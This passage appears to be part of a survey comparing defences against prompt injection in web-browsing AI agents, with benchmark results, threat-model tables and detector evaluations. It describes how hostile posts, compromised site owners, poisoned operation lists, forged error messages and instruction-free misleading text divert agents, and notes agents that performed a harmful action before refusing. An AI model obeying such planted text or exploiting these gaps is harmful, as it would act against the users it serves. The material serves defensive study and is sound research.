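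The advantage depends on the site and model. Two of the three models did better on the shop's administration pages without Baya. A person can reorder an item with one click on the order history page, but a program using the shop's interface has to find the order, create a basket, add the item, supply the addresses and submit the new order.

On *WASP*, attacks diverted Baya 0% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the browser-only agent and 16.2% for the agent with both. No attack achieved the attacker's goal against the browser-only agent, while the rate for the agent with both reached 5.6% with one model on the forum. The results support the claim that page text couldn't steer Baya, but they don't show that Baya prevented much damage compared with an ordinary agent.

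Baya took 327 seconds and cost about $0.70 per task, compared with 60 seconds and $0.16 for the browser-only agent. These figures exclude the work of building and maintaining the list of operations. Chow and colleagues also ran Untrusted Content Masking on GitLab, where it completed 75.3% of tasks at an average of about $4 per task, compared with 92.9% completed by Baya with the same main model. The $4 average is consistent with masking's cost increase of at most 1.84 times, because that figure compares the same screenshot-reading agent with and without masking. Most of the $4 probably comes from that agent, which could take up to 120 steps.

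### Tasks that depend on what the page says

Chow and colleagues divide tasks by how much each one depends on what the agent will read. Adding the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a basket needs only searching, sorting and one known operation. Baya can do this, and it can also summarise reviews, which needs a model to interpret text but still follows steps known in advance.

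Baya can't carry out a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because the email determines the operations. The program would have to take its instructions from text that a stranger might have written, which the design forbids. Baya could safely show the user the email and wait for a new request, but the user would then have to do much of the work.

In Piet and colleagues' analysis of WebArena, the benchmark these tasks come from, 81% of tasks needed no model while running, 19% needed one only to interpret text, and none needed new operations. These results are encouraging, but WebArena's tasks have definite goals so that a program can check the results. Real users also give vague instructions, and many probably want an agent because they don't know what a website or inbox will require.

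Baya also can't use a site that nobody has prepared, or an operation missing from the list. The tests excluded all 31 tasks that involved more than one site. Chow and colleagues accept that an ordinary agent is still better for sites that change often, open-ended exploration and tasks that span many sites.

The other systems need varying amounts of help from the user to handle the boss's email. SPIDES would show the model the email and ask the user for approval before any important action that followed. Untrusted Content Masking would need the user to approve the extracted text. Both rely on the user to decide whether the agent should treat someone else's text as instructions.

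### When the owner's part of the page is hostile

All four systems assume that the site's owner is honest, and each gives the owner a different kind of power. An intruder who takes over the marketplace gains the same power.

In Untrusted Content Masking, the intruder can leave hostile text unlabelled, so the agent reads it. Keeping the labels elsewhere, such as in the browser, would not help much, because an intruder who couldn't unmask the reviews could still write the same instruction in the page's heading.

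Inferred labels have the same weakness. They identify the places where outsiders normally write, but an intruder can write elsewhere. The intruder can also choose the names and structure that the model uses to infer the labels.

SPIDES treats the intruder's text as trusted even though it has no label, as on the hacked forum. The label on the user's saved card doesn't protect the card either, because it lists the shop as a permitted reader.

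With INTACT, the intruder controls the server's responses and the site's own scripts, so the harness doesn't ask for consent. Checking what each element can do helps little, because a site's owner can turn any element into a link or button. The intruder can make a button labelled "Search" submit an order.

Even so, INTACT might limit the damage better than the systems that rely on labels. The model still receives one element at a time, and what it types comes from the user's request or that element, so the intruder's text couldn't easily make the model copy information from elsewhere on the page. But a link could take the agent to another site, and Iqbal didn't test INTACT against a hostile owner.

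With Baya, the intruder can't directly change the program, but can change what a call does, so that one meant to add headphones to the basket orders something else. The weak point is the error messages that the coding agent reads when it repairs a failed program, since they can carry content from the website to the model that chooses the operations. Chow and colleagues require that these messages contain no content from the site, and they exclude any site that breaks this rule from their threat model. An intruder could break it by making an operation fail and writing the error message. Baya itself would have to protect against this, for example by replacing every message with one from a fixed list.

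An attacker could also interfere while the list of operations is being built. Chow and colleagues built theirs by hand, but suggest that an agent could eventually explore each site and write the list itself. They warn that an injection the agent encountered while exploring could influence operations that Baya would later trust. They propose using an account with few privileges, testing each operation and having someone review the results. If those checks missed a harmful operation, it could stay on the list even after the site's owner had removed the intruder and cleaned up the site.

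## How test results depend on the attacker assumed

Chow and colleagues ran the *WASP* attacks, which plant hostile posts on copies of GitLab and a forum, against Baya and an undefended browser agent. On GitLab, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, none of the 48 attacks diverted either agent. On the forum, the attacks diverted the undefended agent in 25% of tests and Baya in none. Someone who saw only the GitLab result could conclude that the two agents were equally safe.

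It helps to split an attack into stages:

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \Pr[R]\;\Pr[C \mid R]\;\Pr[A \mid R, C]$$

- $R$ means that the hostile text reaches the model that chooses the agent's actions.
- $C$ means that the model does what the text asks, which takes skill as well as obedience.
- $A$ means that the harness allows the resulting actions.

The success rate is zero if any one of these factors is zero. Masking and precompiled programs target $R$ by keeping a reviewer's text away from the acting model. Training a model to ignore injections targets $C$, and origin checks and requests for approval target $A$.

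The undefended agent's 0% attack success rate on GitLab came from $C$, and a better-written attack might raise it. The strengthened attacks of Nikolić and colleagues, for example, succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4. The sample is also small. Even if the 48 tests were independent, an agent that falls for 6% of such attacks would resist all 48 about one time in twenty.

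Baya's zero came from $R$ and doesn't depend on how persuasive the post is. But it may not hold against an attacker who controls the site's server, because that attacker could tamper with the operations that Baya's program calls.

### Six threat models side by side

The defences and tests described so far rest on different assumptions about who can be trusted. In this table, "hostile" means the researchers allow for an attacker in that position.

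| Work | Site owner | Users who post | Third parties | The model | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (*WAInjectBench*) | Hostile, whether the site is malicious or hacked | Hostile | No separate category | Not relevant, since the benchmark tests detectors | The agent's behaviour over several steps |
| Nikolić and colleagues (Untrusted Content Masking) | Honest | Hostile | Hostile, including feeds the owner fetches | Attacker chooses its output once it reads hostile content | Script injection, attacks that only make a task fail, compromised browsers |
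| Zverev and colleagues (SPIDES) | Honest on listed sites, hostile elsewhere | Hostile | Hostile inside frames | Attacker chooses its output once it reads hostile content | Script injection, forged requests, browser exploits |
| Iqbal (INTACT) | Honest | Trusted as part of the site | Hostile, in frames or in text that scripts relay | Follows any instruction it reads | Attacks over several pages, attacks that only make a task fail, attacks that don't need the agent |
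| Chow and colleagues (Baya) | Honest | Hostile | Hostile, including sellers and advertisers | Planner never reads the site, and a model that does can return only data | Outcome manipulation, false information, compromised servers |
| Shapira and colleagues (*Mind the Web*) | Not an attacker | Hostile | Hostile advertisers and message senders | Behaves as it did in the tests | Attackers who can run code |

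None of the four defences accounts for an attacker who controls a trusted site. Their low attack success rates therefore don't show how well they would work on a hacked marketplace, however many attacks the researchers tried.

The exclusions also affect what counts as an attack. Chow and colleagues exclude cases where a review persuades an agent to buy the wrong headphones, while Zverev and colleagues count some attacks of this kind as successes. Two defences could therefore respond to the review in the same way but have different reported attack success rates.

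### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ in whether they have white-box or black-box knowledge of the model and in whether they can learn from failed attempts. A fixed attack uses the same text every time, usually written before the researchers chose the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, or sees which attempts fail, and keeps revising the attack.

A test that uses only fixed attacks can make a weak defence look strong. In the WebMCP tests, revised attacks got past a model that had stopped every fixed attack on tool descriptions. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Zverev and colleagues cite it to support their view that defences which only lower the probability of an attack fail against an adaptive attacker. Nikolić and colleagues also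 cite it, as does Iqbal, and all three teams put their main protection outside the model.

Nikolić and colleagues strengthened *WASP* with a simple adaptive procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the title and description of a hostile GitLab issue, and the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, tried its task. If the attack failed, the attacking model received the agent's reasoning and wrote a new version, for up to five rounds. This produced new text for three of the 12 attacker goals, and the other nine kept a template the researchers had chosen by hand. A real attacker wouldn't normally see the agent's reasoning but could run far more than five rounds, so Nikolić and colleagues treat the 17% as a lower bound.

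Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, automated the search on a larger scale. They built copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, as well as an attacking agent with over 200 strategies. The attacking agent chose the hostile text and where to put it, and revised failed attempts. A program then checked whether the harm had happened, for example whether money had moved. After refining the attacks against a stand-in agent, they ran them on several widely used agent frameworks. When the attacker was a third party rather than the user, attacks succeeded most often against agents built with Google's ADK, at 55.7%. Claude Code was the most robust agent overall, but attacks on it still succeeded more than 25% of the time.

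These are general agents, so the figures don't carry over directly to browser agents. The attacker could also do more than write on a web page. Some attacks altered the agent's skills (packaged instructions it loads for particular jobs) or the descriptions of its tools. Those attacks succeeded more often than hostile text in the services themselves, so the 55.7% probably overstates how often a reviewer or advertiser would succeed. Agents were also more vulnerable in email, chat and calendar services than in payment and shopping services.

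Chen and colleagues also observed agents that carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. Google's ADK and OpenAI's Agents SDK did this often, perhaps because they call several tools at once. A test based only on the agent's final reply would have counted some of these attacks as failures.

### Whether the model obeys

Researchers also have to decide how far a model that reads hostile text will obey it. The simplest method is to run a real model and see. These are the shares of *WASP* attacks that diverted agents without a defence in the tests by Chow and colleagues. One agent used only the browser, and the other could also call the operations on Baya's list:

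| Model | GitLab, browser only | Forum, browser only | GitLab, browser and operations | Forum, browser and operations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.2% | 27.8% | 6.2% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 46.0% | 50.0% | 2.1% | 36.1% |

Most of this variation is not visible in the overall averages. The extra operations made DeepSeek's model much harder to divert on GitLab but made Gemini much easier to divert on the forum. Chow and colleagues suggest that operations sometimes help because they return only the requested information, while a page also shows everything around it.

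Almost none of the diverted agents finished the attacker's task. The rates of 2% and 4% for the best two models in Huang and colleagues' advertising tests suggest that newer models can be even harder to divert.

The worst-case model assumption ignores all these differences and sets $\Pr[C \mid R]$ to 1. One reason to accept it is that attackers can repeat an attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

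$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, ten hostile emails to one user would succeed at least once about 18% of the time. A comment that the attacker writes once and 100 agents read would succeed against at least one of them about 87% of the time. These figures assume independent attempts, but a model that ignores one message may ignore the next for the same reason. Repetition still helps the attacker despite that overlap.

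Assuming that the attacker chooses the model's output also makes a result last longer, because a new model can't weaken a defence that holds under that assumption. A measured rate applies only to one version of a model and one set of attacks, and either can change within weeks. OpenAI trains its agents to resist injections, but it conceded in a December 2025 post, which Iqbal quotes, that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

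Assuming that any hostile text could take over the model makes no allowance for models that nearly always ignore such text. A harness built on this assumption has to treat every review the agent reads as a possible takeover, so it shows the user more confirmation requests. Users who see many harmless requests may stop reading them, which makes the agent less safe. The assumption also doesn't help anyone choose between two models, because it treats them as equally easy to hijack.

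The worst case seems the right basis for deciding whether an agent can transfer money or share private messages without approval, because a single failure is serious and may be irreversible. Measured failure rates are more useful for low-stakes, reversible actions, and for estimating the risk that remains when a defence's assumptions fail, for example because of a wrong trust label.

Iqbal's method of instructing a real model to obey injections falls between the two. The model still sometimes missed an instruction or failed to carry it out, so his figures aren't a full worst case. INTACT's planner reached 508 of the attacks that tried to get the agent to use the attacker's own field or button, and proposed using it in 132 of them. If the attacker had chosen the model's output, all 508 could have led to a request for the user's consent.

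### The MicroNet test

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet to compare defences under one threat model. Earlier benchmarks each covered only part of the problem. *WASP* has hostile posts but no ordinary tasks that span several sites, and SOPGuard's benchmark tests only leaks between origins.

MicroNet has 470 pages across 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. The user's trusted list contains 16 of the sites, including every site where the user has an account. The researchers labelled each element on those 16 sites to show whether the site's operator vouches for it and who may read it.

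Of the 56 ordinary tasks, 22 require moving information between origins, and 15 require the agent to read untrusted or private content before it can choose its next action. Of the 56 attacks, 29 are in users' posts, 16 are in third-party frames, and 11 are on websites that the attacker runs. Half are meant to make the agent take an unauthorised action, and the other half are meant to leak private data.

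In 50 of the attacks, the hostile text was an instruction. When it reached the acting model, the test software replaced the model's answer with a fixed series of actions that served the attacker, and the defence then allowed or blocked each action. In the other six, the attacker planted false data that the task relied on. The software couldn't predict what the agent would ask about that data, so the researchers used the models' real answers.

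They ran everything five times on each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in its Sol and Terra versions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The ranges below are from the lowest model to the highest. The totals for the undefended agent, and the task completion rates in every row except the last, are calculated from the separate rates that the researchers published:

| Defence | 50 instruction attacks that succeeded | Six false-data attacks that succeeded | All 56 attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
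|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58.0–97.6% | 40.0–80.0% | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 54.8–77.2% | 30.0–50.0% | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 0% | 43.3–63.3% | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SOPGuard stopped every cross-origin leak in its developers' own tests, but more than half of MicroNet's attacks got past it. The results are compatible because SOPGuard checks only data that crosses origins, and many of these attacks stay within one site or trigger an action without moving data.

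Untrusted Content Masking stopped every instruction attack, and its failures all came from false data that misled the isolated second model. With $r$ for the success rate of the false-data attacks, the total is

$$\frac{50 \times 0 + 6 \times r}{56}.$$

The total is low mainly because there are only six such attacks. If they had made up half of the test, the same defence would have scored between 22% and 32%. The defence's MicroNet score also isn't a full worst case, because the false-data attacks used the models' real answers. An attacker who chose those answers might have succeeded in all six, for a total of 10.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had already named the weakness to false data as a limitation of their design, so the test confirms that limitation and doesn't contradict their claim about control-flow hijacking.

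SPIDES can also show the agent false data, but the harness then requires the user's approval for important actions and for unauthorised transfers of private data. The zero therefore depends partly on the answers of a simulated user. In the instruction attacks, the simulated user refused every request that came from the attacker's fixed series of actions. In the false-data attacks, it refused any request that GPT-5.6 Sol judged to have been influenced by the attacker's text. A real user who has just asked the agent to buy something may not notice that the account number is wrong.

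The researchers also tested a modified form of Untrusted Content Masking, in which the second model can write free text but the acting model never sees its answers. This version blocked every attack too, without asking the user anything, but it completed fewer ordinary tasks than SPIDES with every model because the agent couldn't reveal a hidden value when its next step depended on one.

With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed 67.1% of ordinary tasks, while the undefended agent completed 58.2%. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of the undefended agent's responses when documents contained login details or phishing messages. SPIDES hid those documents from the acting model, so the filters blocked fewer of its responses. The same filters may explain why fewer attacks succeeded against the undefended Opus 5.5, but Zverev and colleagues didn't test this. SPIDES costs an estimated $0.37 to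 $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for the undefended agent.

The team that designed SPIDES also designed the MicroNet benchmark, which suits SPIDES. Every label was in place and intended to be correct, and the benchmark measures exactly the two harms that SPIDES tracks. No attacker took over a site on the trusted list, the case in which SPIDES would be weakest. The researchers weren't necessarily unfair to the other defences, and Zverev was also a joint first author of Untrusted Content Masking. But SPIDES's result of zero needs testing by another team, preferably with some labels missing and a trusted site under an attacker's control.

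### What detectors catch

A detector tries to recognise hostile content before the agent acts on it, so it needs no labels and no list of trusted sites. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues tested 12 detectors, including combinations of detectors, on 991 hostile pieces of text and 2,022 hostile images, along with harmless samples of each.

The detectors work in different ways. One asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. PromptArmor simply asks GPT-4o whether the text contains a malicious instruction. Others are classifiers trained on earlier examples. The combined detectors below raise an alarm if any single detector does:

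| Attack | Explicit instruction in the text? | Text detectors combined | Image detectors combined |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| EIA, text that guides the agent to a hidden field | Yes | 100% | 84% |
| EIA | No | 0% | Not tested |
| Pop-ups | Yes | 1% | 85% |
| *WASP* posts | Yes | 61% | 100% |
| VPI, pop-ups | Yes | 98% | 95%, with messages |
| VPI, emails and messages | Yes | 71% | 95%, with pop-ups |
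| Altered product pictures, by their captions | Yes | 40% | 29%, all pictures |
| Altered product pictures, by their captions | No | 8% | 29%, all pictures |
| WebInject, altered page colours | No text | Not tested | 13% |

The text detectors caught about 17 of the 390 pieces of text that had no explicit instruction. Either a site owner or an ordinary seller can exploit this by describing a false situation and leaving the agent to draw the conclusion.

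Liu and colleagues also rewrote the *WASP* posts by hand to remove explicit instructions while keeping their purpose, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. They call this an adaptive attack, but they didn't revise the text in response to the detector's results, and they acknowledge that they tested no attacks optimised against the detectors. They didn't check whether the rewritten posts still worked on an agent, so some of the missed posts may have been harmless.

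Detection of the pop-ups depended heavily on the form of the input. The text detectors missed nearly all of them because other words surrounded the instruction, while GPT-4o recognised 75% from screenshots. Tiny changes to colours, by contrast, were hard to find in an image, and there was often no suspicious text to find either.

More training helped only with the kinds of attack it covered. A classifier whose training included *WASP* posts caught 90% of new *WASP* posts but none of the text from any other attack.

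False alarms limit how many detectors a harness can combine. The combined text detectors flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issues, and the pages in that part of the benchmark had about 6.7 such pieces of text each. If false alarms were independent, the share of harmless pages with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0248)^{6.717} \approx 15.5\%.$$

An agent that stopped at every alarm would abandon about one harmless page in six or seven. PromptArmor alone flagged only 0.25% of the comments and issues, and it caught as many of the *WASP* posts as the combination did. It could be useful as one layer of a defence, but text it passes may still be unsafe.

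### Injections on live websites

Laboratory tests show what an attacker could do, but they don't show who is attempting it. Iqbal cites two surveys from 2026 as evidence that injections aimed at agents already appear on live websites. One is by Google and the other is by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

In the cases from Google's scan described earlier, the site owners had written the instructions themselves, mostly to influence summaries or search rankings. Few of them would count as attackers as the defence papers use the term. But they put the instructions in parts of the page that they control. A harness that assumes the owner is honest will trust those parts, and masking users' posts would not remove the instructions.

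Hostile posts also occur, as shown by the attempts to influence research agents through a Reddit community on medical supplements. A survey of public pages can miss such posts if moderators delete them first, and it doesn't cover emails or private messages. Field surveys are therefore better at finding instructions from site owners than from people who post or send messages, so their counts aren't a sound basis for deciding which attackers a defence can ignore.
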